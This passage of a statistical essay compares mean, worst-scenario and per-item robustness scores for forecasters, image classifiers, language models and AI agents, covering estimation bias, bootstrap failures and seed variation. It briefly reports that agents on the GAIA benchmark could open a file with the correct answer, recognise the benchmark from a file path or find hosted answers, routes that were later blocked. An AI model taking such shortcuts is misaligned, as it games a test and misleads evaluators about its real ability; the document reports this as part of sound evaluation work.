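For the MSD classifier on CIFAR10, the overlap between attack types is almost complete. The worst type defeats the classifier on 52.0% of images, and the other two add only one percentage point, although one of them defeats it on 47.0% of images by itself. For the MAX classifier on MNIST, the other types add 8.9 points. The overlap therefore depends on the model as well as the attacks, so a tester has to measure it for each model.

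Later work on these attacks has kept the per-item score. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, use it as their main measure, which they call "union accuracy", and their training method reached 53.3% on CIFAR10. For ordinary image corruptions such as blur, they report an average over severity levels instead. This split is sensible because an attacker can choose the worst change for each image, while ordinary corruptions are not chosen to make the model fail.

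A model that passes every scenario separately may still fail when they are combined. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker pixel change with a smaller rotation, the MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A per-item score of 70% means that the model gets 70% of items right under every tested fault applied alone. A sensor can be noisy and drifting at once, and the score under both faults may be lower.

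### Reworded questions and disturbed agents

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, used the per-item score in a broad comparison of 30 language models. Its robustness test makes mild changes to each input, such as misspellings and different capitalization. If $T_1, \dots, T_k$ are the changes, $y_i$ is the correct answer to input $x_i$, and $m$ is the score for one answer, then

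$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j}\, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

One of the "changes" leaves the input as it is, so a question the model gets wrong in its original form also counts against its robustness, and robustness can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. Accuracy and robustness were very strongly correlated in the results, which the HELM team attributed partly to how it measured robustness. Some models still scored much lower on robustness. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, but its score dropped from 72.6% for accuracy to 38.9% for robustness.

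For AI agents, Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, recommends testing each task under perturbations such as noisy instructions, a changed screen layout or unreliable tools. The survey gives a pair of formulas. RobustSucc is the share of all runs that succeed, counting each task once under each perturbation, and WorstSucc is the share of tasks that the agent completes under every perturbation. In the notation used above,

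$$\text{RobustSucc} = A_{\text{mean}} \qquad\qquad \text{WorstSucc} = A_{\text{item}}$$

Like Tramèr and Boneh's pair, these formulas leave out the worst-scenario score, which can hide whether one perturbation causes all the failures. With three perturbations and 100 tasks, a RobustSucc of 90% and a WorstSucc of 70% could mean that each perturbation breaks 10 different tasks, or that one breaks 30 and the others break none, leaving an engineer a single fault to fix. The worst-scenario score is 90% in the first case and 70% in the second.

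Both approaches are in use. *Brittlebench* averages over questions within each kind of change. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models protect personal information, also starts from an accuracy for each wording of each question. But it reports the lowest of these accuracies, which for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.651 against a mean of 0.810. Some of its questions seem hard in any wording, so a low minimum may come from a hard question rather than an unlucky wording.

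In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) use the per-item score. Their tool, BenchDrift, rewords each benchmark problem about 20 times on average, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They ran eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally worded, but it solved every version, including the original, for only 38.2% of them.

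Failures overlapped less in BenchDrift than in the attacks on images. On the published averages, about 77% of the answers that were right at first became wrong under at least one rewording. The most harmful kind of rewording, which splits a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% wrong, and adding whitespace made only 11.7% wrong. The comparison is approximate because BenchDrift chooses rewordings to suit each problem, so each kind covers a different set of problems. Still, the risk for someone who words a question in one particular way is much lower than 77%.

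### Persistent faults and single requests

The worst-scenario score suits persistent faults, such as a sensor that stays stuck for a week. The operator wants to know how well the whole system would do during the worst such week. In the 100-item example, the system scores 90% under any of the three faults. The per-item score of 70% would be too low, because no single fault breaks all 30 vulnerable items.

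The per-item score is the right one when each request matters separately and the fault can change from one request to the next. Suppose the 100 items are payment instructions for an agent, and the three scenarios are failures of three different tools. If no instruction fails in more than one scenario, the agent completes 70 of them whichever tool is down, and each of the other 30 fails only when one particular tool is down. An attacker who can read each instruction before choosing which tool to disable would make all 30 fail. If one tool fails at random during each request instead, the agent completes 90% of the instructions on average.

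For the worst-scenario score, an imagined opponent must choose one fault in advance and use it on every item, while for the per-item score the opponent sees each item before choosing a fault. The worst-scenario score usually fits sensor faults and outages better, and the per-item score usually fits deliberate attacks better. Neither fits rewordings very well, since users choose their own words but rarely choose the ones that will confuse the model.

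SensorFault-Bench draws severities at random, so a per-item score that takes the largest of a window's eight errors would partly reflect which scenario happened to draw a high severity. To claim that an item is safe under any fault, evaluators need to test it at fixed severities, including the strongest.

### More scenarios and random variation

An extra scenario lowers the worst-scenario accuracy only if accuracy under it is lower than under every other scenario. It lowers the per-item score if it breaks even one item that passed under all the others, so a mild scenario can lower that score. The table assumes that every scenario breaks 10% of the items.

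| Scenarios | Mean and worst scenario | Per-item, same items fail | Per-item, independent failures | Per-item, different items fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 43% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 35% | 0% |

Thakur and colleagues measured this effect by counting the problems with at least one rewording that changed whether the model was right, in either direction. With all the rewordings, 67.2% of problems met this criterion. Testing one randomly chosen rewording per problem identified 30% of these problems, while testing five identified 74% and testing ten identified 93%. The number of rewordings in their data ranges from 3 to 92 per problem, so some problems are tested much more strictly than others. Comparisons between models are still fair because all the models answer the same rewordings, but this variation makes per-item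 scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

Random variation between runs lowers the per-item score in the same way. Suppose the faults have no effect, but the model's answers vary and it passes each item 95% of the time. It then passes an item under all eight scenarios with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. The mean stays at about 95%, but the per-item score makes the model look seriously fragile when it isn't. The size of the effect depends on how the variation is spread across items. If the model always passes 90% of the items and passes the other 10% half the time, the mean is again 95% but the per-item score is about 90%.

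A simple check is to run every item eight times without any fault and calculate the same per-item score. Only the part of the drop beyond this baseline is evidence that the faults did harm. Xu also recommends repeating each task with different random seeds and reporting the variance, which would show whether few or many items are unstable.

Thakur and colleagues dealt with the problem by running the models at temperature 0, which removes random sampling from the choice of words. A small change to the input can still flip a borderline answer, so they also checked whether the broken answers were ones in which the model had low confidence. Rewordings broke 38.1% of the least confident correct answers and 18.5% of the most confident ones. If the probabilities a model assigns to its words are a fair guide to its confidence, uncertainty explains part of the effect but not all of it.

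Mistakes in the test itself add up in the same way, because one faulty rewording or one wrong mark from an automatic grader is enough to fail an item. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, Phi-4 answered a reworded problem by saying that it didn't have enough information. If the rewording had dropped one of the measurements, that reply was correct. Language models wrote, checked and graded all the rewordings, and no human verified a sample. With other models in these roles, the average drop from the original accuracy to the per-item score shrank from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2. The order of the tested models hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

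## Allowing for noise in the worst-scenario score

Each degradation is an estimate from a limited sample of test items, so chance makes some estimates too high and others too low. These errors tend to cancel in a mean over scenarios. The worst-scenario score is the highest of these estimates, which is often one that chance has made too high, so the score is too high on average.

### How large the bias is

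Suppose a model's true degradation is 1.20 under all eight scenarios, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05. The mean-scenario score averages 1.20, as it should, and its own standard error is only 0.018. The true worst-scenario score is also 1.20, but the reported one is that low only if all eight estimates are 1.20 or less, which happens in one test out of 256. On average, the reported score is

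$$1.20 + 1.42 \times 0.05 \approx 1.27$$

where 1.42 is the expected value of the largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws that value is 2.51, so with 100 such scenarios the score averages 1.33. The model is equally robust in both tests.

The bias doesn't depend on the errors being normal. If each estimate $\hat D_p$ is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_p \hat D_p\Big] \ge \max_p \mathbb{E}\big[\hat D_p\big] = \max_p D_p$$

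This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the two sides are equal only if the truly worst scenario is certain to have the highest estimate. He also gives an upper limit on the bias for independent estimates, whatever their distribution. For the eight scenarios here, that limit is 0.13, about twice the bias with normal errors.

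### What makes it smaller or larger

The bias almost disappears when one scenario is much worse than the rest. Model A from the earlier examples has a degradation of 3.00 with stuck sensors and 1.05 under everything else. With a standard error of 0.05, stuck sensors will always come out worst, and the worst-scenario score will be right on average. Model B has a degradation of 1.30 under all eight faults, but its worst-scenario score would average 1.37 with the same standard error.

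Noise therefore penalizes models whose weaknesses are evenly spread. A rival with a degradation of 1.35 under one fault and 1.05 under the others would have a measured worst-scenario score of 1.35 on average and would usually beat B, although B's true worst-scenario score is better. Even a small gap between scenarios reduces the bias. With only two scenarios, the bias is 0.028 if they tie, 0.010 if their true degradations are 0.05 apart, and 0.003 if they are 0.10 apart.

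Running every scenario on the same test items also helps. An unusually hard batch of items then tends to raise or lower all eight estimates together, which makes the score less certain but doesn't favor any one scenario. If the errors of any two scenarios have correlation $\rho$, the bias for eight tied scenarios is

$$1.42 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.75, the bias is 0.036, half its value in the independent case. SensorFault-Bench uses the same sample of windows for the clean run and all eight faults, so its bias should also be smaller than in the independent case.

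Unequal sample sizes make the problem worse. Suppose one of the eight tied scenarios has a sixteenth as many test items as the others, so its standard error is 0.20. It then comes out worst about 37% of the time instead of 12.5%, and the mean worst-scenario score rises from 1.27 to 1.32. Recorded faults can easily produce such unequal samples, because a site may have thousands of hours of noisy readings but only a few dozen hours with a stuck sensor.

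Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in comparisons of a classifier's performance across social groups. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated several summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All the summaries were too high on average, even when the classifier was equally good for every group, and the bias grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Leaving out the small groups would remove some of the bias but could also hide a real problem. The same is true of faults with few tests, so collecting more data on them is better than dropping them.

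### Repeat runs of SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues measured how much their scores depend on which test windows and faults are drawn. They evaluated the same trained models five times, each time drawing 10,000 windows and new random severities and fault positions. The table compares the four repeats with the original run for seven models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Average change in worst-scenario score | Largest change | Models with the same worst fault, least stable repeat |
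|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air | 0.037 | 0.106 | 4 of 7 |
| Wind turbine | 0.011 | 0.041 | 6 of 7 |
| ETTh1 (transformer) | 0.004 | 0.015 | 6 of 7 |
| Traffic | 0.008 | 0.062 | 7 of 7 |

The scores moved little, and the order of the models was nearly the same in every run (the lowest rank correlation between any two runs was 0.929). The worst fault for each model was less stable. In one repeat on Beijing Air, it changed for three of the seven models, although only one of those changes was to a different class of fault. When two faults do almost the same damage, the worst fault can easily change while the score hardly moves. An engineer can be fairly confident that a model is most sensitive to, say, corrupted values, but less confident that noise harms it more than attenuation.

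Averaging the five worst-scenario scores would make the result steadier without removing the bias, because each of the five is already a maximum. It is better to average each scenario's degradation over the five runs first and then take the maximum. In the example with eight tied scenarios, this would reduce the bias from 0.071 to 0.032.

Windmann and colleagues also published 95% bootstrap intervals. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the test results and recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. These are the intervals for the two models with the lowest worst-scenario degradation on each dataset. (TSMixer is a simple feed-forward network.)

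| Dataset | Best model | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air | TSMixer, 1.153 (1.119 to 1.197) | Chronos-2, 1.230 (1.190 to 1.296) |
| Wind turbine | GRU, 1.064 (1.056 to 1.072) | Chronos-2, 1.160 (1.146 to 1.178) |
| ETTh1 | GRU, 1.064 (1.059 to 1.069) | TSMixer, 1.169 (1.164 to 1.177) |
| Traffic | DLinear, 1.177 (1.171 to 1.183) | Seasonal naive, 1.210 (1.198 to 1.221) |

Most of the intervals are narrow, but they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test windows. They treat as fixed the trained model, the scenarios, the severity distribution and the random faults already applied to each window. They are also of little use for predicting results in other periods. The Beijing test data cover about 4,800 hours, so 10,000 draws must include many repeats, and a different season could give different results. Retraining the same kind of model can change the score by far more than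 one would expect from any of these intervals.

### PatchTST's three training runs

Windmann and colleagues repeated the whole training process for five kinds of forecaster with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, and here it also determined which settings the search tried. Each search tried up to 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. In 18 of the 20 combinations of forecaster and dataset, the worst-scenario degradation varied by no more than 0.118 across the seeds. PatchTST on Beijing Air was very different:

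| Training seed | Clean error | Worst-scenario fault-time error | Worst-scenario degradation | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.338 | 0.465 | 1.376 | Noise |
| 1001 | 0.333 | 1.154 | 3.460 | Spike |
| 1002 | 0.330 | 0.445 | 1.347 | Noise |

The three models are almost equally good on clean data, so those results would not show a user the second model's weakness. Under its worst fault, its error is about two and a half times that of the other two.

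To find out why, Windmann and colleagues went back to the search for seed 1001 and tested all 14 configurations whose validation error was within 3% of the best. They fell into two groups. The first group combined a large embedding width (the number of values the network uses to represent each stretch of readings) with a high learning rate (the size of the steps it takes in training).

| Configurations | Number | Average clean error | Worst-scenario degradation | Average degradation | Worst fault |
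|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128, learning rate 0.001 | 4 | 0.340 | 1.742 to 3.460 | 2.388 | Spike |
| All others | 10 | 0.336 | 1.284 to 1.395 | 1.332 | Noise |

Neither the width nor the learning rate seems to be enough by itself to explain the high degradation. The one configuration with the same width but a lower learning rate had a degradation of 1.358, and two with the same learning rate but a width of 16 had 1.395 and 1.321. Other settings also differed between configurations, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. The selection was also arbitrary, because the search chose the configuration with the highest degradation of all 14 when the runner-up, with a degradation of 1.332, had a validation error only 0.72% higher.

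Researchers have seen the same pattern in other fields. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers retrained models, usually changing only the random starting weights. It reports that the models had nearly identical ordinary test scores, but that their results on stress tests, such as pixelated images, sometimes varied ten times as much. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that doing well on one stress test was often a poor guide to doing well on another.

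Whether the 3.460 is noise depends on what the score is meant to describe. For the model trained with seed 1001, it is almost certainly a real defect. In the repeat runs, which used the models from seed 42, redrawing the windows and faults never moved a Beijing score by more than 0.106. Three other configurations also had the same weakness to spikes. Anyone about to deploy the seed 1001 model should reject it or protect it from spikes. The maximum is useful here because it exposes the problem clearly. The mean-scenario score for the seed 42 model was 1.162, and it would have been between 1.42 and 1.47 if only the result under spikes had risen to 3.460. That increase is visible but looks much less serious than a tripled error.

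As a description of PatchTST in general, however, 3.460 is one draw from a very wide distribution, and so is 1.347. A benchmark that trained each forecaster once could have published either. The average of the three scores, 2.061, is not close to any of them, so publishing all three is more informative. Taking the worst score across seeds would add another maximum, which also tends to rise as the number of seeds grows.

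Three seeds may not be enough to find such a defect. If 4 out of 14 plausible configurations have it and each training run picks one of the 14 at random, three runs will all miss it 36% of the time, five runs 19% of the time, and ten runs about 3% of the time. These figures are rough because the 14 configurations all come from one search.

### A procedure for testers

1. **Use the same test items for every scenario, and enough of them.** With eight tied scenarios and independent errors, the bias is 1.42 standard errors. Keeping it below 0.02 requires a standard error of 0.014, which takes about 13 times as many items as a standard error of 0.05.
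2. **Choose the worst scenario on one half of the data and measure it on the other.** Then swap the halves and average the two results, which statisticians call cross-fitting. For time series, the halves should be separate periods, because neighboring windows share most of their readings.
3. **Resample the whole calculation.** Each bootstrap draw should pick a new set of test items, use it for the clean error and every scenario, recalculate all the degradations and take the maximum again. Resampling only the scenario that came out worst ignores the uncertainty about which one it is.
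4. **Train each model with several seeds.** Repeat the search for settings as well if users would normally run their own search, and publish the score for every seed.
5. **Compare models on the same items and faults, and calculate an interval for the difference between them.** Suppose two scores are 0.08 apart and each has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 2.5.

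Pairing removes noise that the models share, but not differences between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on medical imaging studies to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. On Beijing Air, a paired comparison using only PatchTST's second model would have been misleading about PatchTST in general, however precise it was for that one model.

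### What sample splitting can and can't fix

Splitting works because the luck that made a scenario look worst on one half of the data doesn't carry over to the other half. With the eight tied scenarios, the split estimate averages 1.20, the correct value. But if the scenarios really differ, the one that looks worst on the first half will sometimes not be the true worst, which makes the estimate too low on average. Van Hasselt proved this and also showed that this error can be larger than the error that splitting removes.

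If two scenarios have true degradations of 1.25 and 1.15 and standard errors of 0.05 on the full data, the standard errors on half the data are 0.071, and the tester picks the wrong scenario as the worst 16% of the time. The split estimate averages 1.234, while the ordinary maximum on all the data averages 1.253, which is much closer to the true value of 1.25. The split estimate also understates the harm, which is the more dangerous error for a safety decision.

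van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator of the largest mean is unbiased in every case, even for two normal distributions. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared corrections for experiments that pick the best of several treatments, where the same bias makes the winner look too good. In their simulations, cross-fitting had the least bias when two treatments were equally good, and the uncorrected estimate did best when one was much better than the other. They also found that using all the data is the best way to identify the winner, even if another method estimates its value better.

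For a robustness test, it makes sense to use all the data to name the worst scenario and to publish the split estimate beside the ordinary maximum. If the two values are close, the bias is probably small. If they are far apart, several scenarios may be nearly tied, and readers should not read much into which one ranked worst.

### Where the ordinary bootstrap fails

Near ties also make the bootstrap less reliable, including the version in step 3. Resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy, and both sources of noise raise the maximum on average. With eight scenarios tied at 1.20, the reported score averages 1.27 and the resampled scores average 1.30, so the interval tends to be too high.

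The error can be calculated for normal, independent errors. A 95% interval reaches down to the true value only if at least 2.5% of the resampled maxima are 1.20 or lower. For a single scenario, the share of resampled estimates at or below 1.20 is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Call it $U_i$. The share for the maximum is the product of the eight, so the chance that the interval contains the true value is about

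$$P(U_1 U_2 \cdots U_8 \ge 0.025) \approx 0.035$$

An interval labeled 95% would contain the right answer 3.5% of the time. With two tied scenarios the figure is 88%, and with one clear worst scenario it is the intended 95%. The standard error doesn't appear in the formula, so more test items would make the interval narrower but no more likely to contain the right answer. The failure is less severe when the scenarios share test items.

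*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), a review, gives a simpler example of the same failure. If an estimate is the larger of zero and a sample average, and the true average is exactly zero, the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong distribution however large the sample is. This happens because the maximum has a kink where the two values are equal, and the theory behind the bootstrap needs a smooth function there. In simulations of the largest of several probabilities, *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small and moderate samples. Lum and colleagues had an even worse result for the variance between groups: when all the groups were equal, none of the ordinary 95% intervals in 1,000 simulations contained the true value.

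One of several corrections draws fewer items in each resample than the test contains, but Berman and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how many fewer, and there is little theory to guide that choice. A simpler method is to calculate a separate interval for each of the eight scenarios, with an error rate of 5%/8, or 0.625%, instead of 5%. The largest of the eight lower limits and the largest of the eight upper limits form an interval for the true worst-scenario score. This interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time if the separate intervals are accurate, even when scenarios tie or share test items. In the example it would run from about 1.13 to 1.41, which is wide but includes 1.20. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) develops other intervals for a selected extreme and extends them to the true maximum.

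Leaderboards add another selection effect, in the opposite direction. The model in first place has the lowest of many noisy worst-scenario scores, so some of its lead is probably luck. This effect grows with the number of models that have similar scores. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a correction for top-ranked models that adds a small amount of random noise to the selection and then allows for it in the interval. Benchmark organizers can also rerun the leading models on new test items before announcing a winner.

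## How far the choice changes the ranking of models

Because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, the mean and the maximum can give very different numbers and still rank the models identically. They can also put different models first on the same data, as with models A and B. With real models, the two rules produced mostly the same order for forecasters with faulty sensors and for AI agents. The orders differed more for image classifiers facing a large number of attacks.

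### Seven forecasters ranked both ways

Windmann and colleagues tested the choice on SensorFault-Bench. They replaced the maximum over scenarios with the mean and kept everything else the same: the seven forecasters, eight fault scenarios, severities and degradation measure. The last two columns below are derived from their published scores.

| Dataset | Best by mean | Best by worst scenario | Rank correlation | Pairs of models that swap order (of 21) |
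|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air | TSMixer, 1.068 | TSMixer, 1.153 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wind turbine | GRU, 1.027 | GRU, 1.064 | 0.89 | 2 |
| ETTh1 (transformer) | GRU, 1.021 | GRU, 1.064 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Traffic | GRU, 1.071 | DLinear, 1.177 | 0.75 | 4 |

The top model is the same under both scores on three of the four datasets, and 78 of the 84 pairs of models keep their order. On the wind turbine dataset, PatchTST is fourth by worst scenario but sixth by mean, behind TSMixer and DLinear. The three means are within 0.007 of each other, so these models are nearly tied. The change is larger on Traffic, where the GRU falls from first place to fourth.

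A pass mark can give different results under the two rules even when they rank the models in the same order. Suppose a buyer rejects any model with a score above 1.2. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, 25 pass if the score is the mean and 7 pass if it is the worst scenario. On Beijing Air, where the two rankings are identical, six models pass by the mean and one by the worst scenario.

### Why the Traffic rankings differ

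The GRU does well under most faults on Traffic but badly under one. Removing the worst scenario from the published mean gives each model's average over the other seven. The last column gives the worst scenario's share of a model's total extra error, where a degradation of 1.284 counts as 0.284 extra.

| Traffic dataset | Mean | Worst scenario | Average of the other seven | Worst scenario's share of extra error |
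|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.071 | 1.284 | 1.041 | 50% |
| DLinear | 1.081 | 1.177 | 1.067 | 27% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.087 | 1.210 | 1.069 | 30% |
| ModernTCN | 1.111 | 1.265 | 1.089 | 30% |
| TSMixer | 1.113 | 1.290 | 1.088 | 32% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.293 | 1.911 | 1.205 | 39% |
| PatchTST | 1.296 | 1.676 | 1.242 | 29% |

Half of the GRU's extra error comes from a single fault, compared with about 30% for most of the other models. If the same fault is the worst for both the GRU and DLinear, the GRU has the lower expected degradation as long as that fault makes up less than about 20% of faulty operation. The equally weighted mean gives that fault a weight of 12.5%.

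Chronos-2 and PatchTST also swap places. Their means differ by only 0.003, but their worst-scenario scores differ by 0.235. A reader who saw only the means would think the two models were about equally sensitive to faults.

How far the GRU falls in the ranking depends partly on random variation between training runs. Over three runs, its worst-scenario degradation on Traffic was 1.284, 1.187 and 1.228, which put it fourth, second and third. DLinear scored 1.177 and came first in all three. Windmann and colleagues published the means for only the first run, in which the GRU led DLinear by just 0.010. DLinear's first place by worst scenario is therefore better established than the GRU's first place by mean.

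An engineer choosing between DLinear and the GRU may not need to choose between average and worst-scenario scores, because DLinear has the lower error both on average during faults (0.740 against 0.778) and in its worst scenario (0.806 against 0.932). The GRU leads on mean degradation because that measure divides by each model's clean error, and the GRU's is higher.

The harder choice on Traffic is between PatchTST and ModernTCN. ModernTCN has the lower worst-scenario error, but PatchTST has the lower average error during faults, 0.587 against 0.639. If the same fault is worst for both models, PatchTST has the lower expected error unless that fault makes up more than about two thirds of faulty operation. That seems unlikely at most sites, so PatchTST is probably the better choice unless there is evidence that the fault is that common.

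### The measure matters more than the aggregation rule

The same published scores let us compare the choice between the mean and the maximum with the choice of whether to divide by the clean error. Each number below is the rank correlation between two orderings of the seven forecasters.

| Dataset | Mean against maximum, using degradation | Mean against maximum, using fault-time error | Degradation against fault-time error, using the mean |
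|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Wind turbine | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| ETTh1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| Traffic | 0.75 | 0.92 | −0.52 |

Ranking models by maximum instead of mean leaves most of the order unchanged, whether the tester measures degradation or error during faults. The order changes a great deal when the tester switches from degradation to error during faults, and on Traffic the change is closer to a reversal. On ETTh1, the GRU is the best of the seven models by mean degradation but the second worst by mean error during faults.

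With seven models per dataset these correlations are rough, but the gap is large. A benchmark paper that explains why it uses the maximum but not why it uses a ratio leaves the more important choice unexplained, at least for these forecasters.

### Agents with three kinds of disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an AI agent's headline robustness score by averaging three of the capped accuracy ratios described earlier. The ratios cover tool faults, changes to data formats and interfaces, and reworded prompts. A higher ratio is better, so the worst-case score is the lowest of the three.

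One of their two benchmarks is GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They use 165 of its tasks. An earlier table of 12 agents, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, contains a clear reversal:

| Agent's normal accuracy | Tool faults | Changed interfaces | Reworded prompts | Published mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
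| 20.0% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The first agent has the higher mean because it handles tool faults and changed interfaces well. The second has the higher minimum because all three of its scores are above 0.70. Someone whose users phrase requests unpredictably would care most about the rewording column, where the second agent keeps more of its accuracy. But the second agent is less accurate to begin with, so the first still answers more of the reworded questions correctly, about 21% against 16%.

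165 tasks may be too few to establish that the minimums really differ. The first agent's accuracy corresponds to about 49 tasks normally and 35 with reworded prompts, and the second agent's to about 33 normally and 25 with changed interfaces. If the first agent had solved about three more reworded tasks, the two minimums would have been equal.

A rough standard error supports the same conclusion. With one run per task and independent errors, it is about 0.14 for the score of 0.70 and 0.18 for the score of 0.76, so the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.23. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, but even if this reduced the error as much as using five times as many tasks, the standard error would be about 0.10. Using the same tasks in both conditions should reduce it further, though we can't tell from the published scores by how much. The reversal illustrates well how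 the rules differ, but it is weak evidence about these two agents.

The ratio can be measured more precisely for more accurate agents, because its denominator is larger. An agent that falls from 75% to 66% has a ratio of 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.06 under the same assumptions. The ratios of two such agents would still need to differ by almost 0.2 for an evaluator to tell them apart with much confidence from a single run of each.

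### Why the current agent rankings agree

Rabanser and colleagues have since replaced those results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version adds newer models and blocks three ways of getting the GAIA answers. Agents could previously open a file that contained the correct answer, recognize the benchmark from a file path, or find the answers on websites that hosted copies. The update also fixes a missing software import that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

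The new table, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, covers 15 agents. Ranking them by the lowest of the three scores gives almost the same order as ranking them by the mean, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. Three of the 105 pairs reverse, all with means that differ by less than 0.01. One reversal involves OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Princeton's *Agent* page lists at 62.8% accuracy. GPT-5.5 has a lower mean than an agent with 79.2% accuracy (0.957 against 0.960) but a higher minimum (0.91 against 0.88).

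The rankings agree because nearly all the agents have the same weakness. Reworded prompts give the lowest score for 13 of the 15. Of the other two, one scores 1.00 on everything and one does worst under tool faults. Most scores for faults and interfaces are at or near 1.00. If both are exactly 1.00 and the score for rewording is $x$, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1 + 1 + x}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = x$$

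The worst-scenario score and the mean both rise with $x$, so they must rank the agents in the same order. In effect, the mean ranks agents by their rewording scores but shrinks the differences to a third of their size. This can still mislead people who read the scores as well as the ranks. Three agents have a published mean of 0.91, which sounds reassuring, but their rewording scores are 0.82, 0.77 and 0.74.

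Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but stumble over changes in wording. The strength of the faults may explain part of this. Their procedure starts a fault in 20% of tool calls and then allows up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. In the published pseudocode, the test software makes these attempts itself. All three fail only

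$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$$

of the time, so a call ends in a failure that the agent has to handle about 2.1% of the time. An agent that makes 20 calls would meet at least one such failure in roughly a third of its tasks.

The rewordings are harder to avoid because every task in that condition has a new prompt, written to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Agents can also be vulnerable to tool failures, which cut the task-completion score by more than half when Iannillo and Owotogbe injected them in their experiments. A stronger fault setting on GAIA might expose different weaknesses in different agents, and the mean and the minimum could then rank the agents differently more often.

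### Many attacks and a very low minimum

Image classifiers provide a more extreme case. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 existing classifiers designed to resist attacks. They applied nine types of attack, including pixel changes, color shifts and elastic distortions, to small color photographs. Each type had 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in total.

They score a classifier against specialists. If $\text{acc}(f,P)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ under attack $P$, and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a standard network trained on that particular attack, the two headline scores are

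$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(f) = 100 \times \frac{1}{180}\sum_P \frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} \qquad\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(f) = 100 \times \min_P \frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

The competitiveness ratio (CR) divides a network's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a specialist network trained for that attack, and higher is better. Because of this division, an attack doesn't determine the worst score just because it is hard for every network. A low score means that the specialist did much better.

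Choosing between average and worst-case scores changes which of the 16 classifiers ranks first. The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores came fourth, fifth and sixth by average. They also had the lowest accuracy on clean images, around 72%, compared with 88.87% for the leader by average, so the two winners suit quite different users.

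Dai and colleagues concluded that defenses had made progress on average but that all of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The photographs fall into ten classes, so guessing is right about 10% of the time. A worst-case score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3% under the worst-case attack. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker picks changes that push the classifier toward a wrong answer.

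These results are for classifiers available in 2023, but they are still a useful example of what happens when the worst case covers a very large set of conditions. The minimum here is taken over attack type and strength together, while SensorFault-Bench averages over severity first. Also, no classifier had been trained on all the attacks in the test. With 180 conditions tested, every classifier had a severe weakness in at least one.

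The worst-case scores are so low that their ranking is hard to use. The top three classifiers scored 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, gaps too small to justify choosing one over another for security. The scores do show that none of the 16 classifiers was safe against an attacker who could use any of these methods, which is not apparent from the average of 67.76. Results by attack type are more helpful for choosing a classifier. Spatial distortions were generally the hardest to resist, and the classifiers that handled them best ranked only sixth and seventh by average.

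### Small groups of people or images

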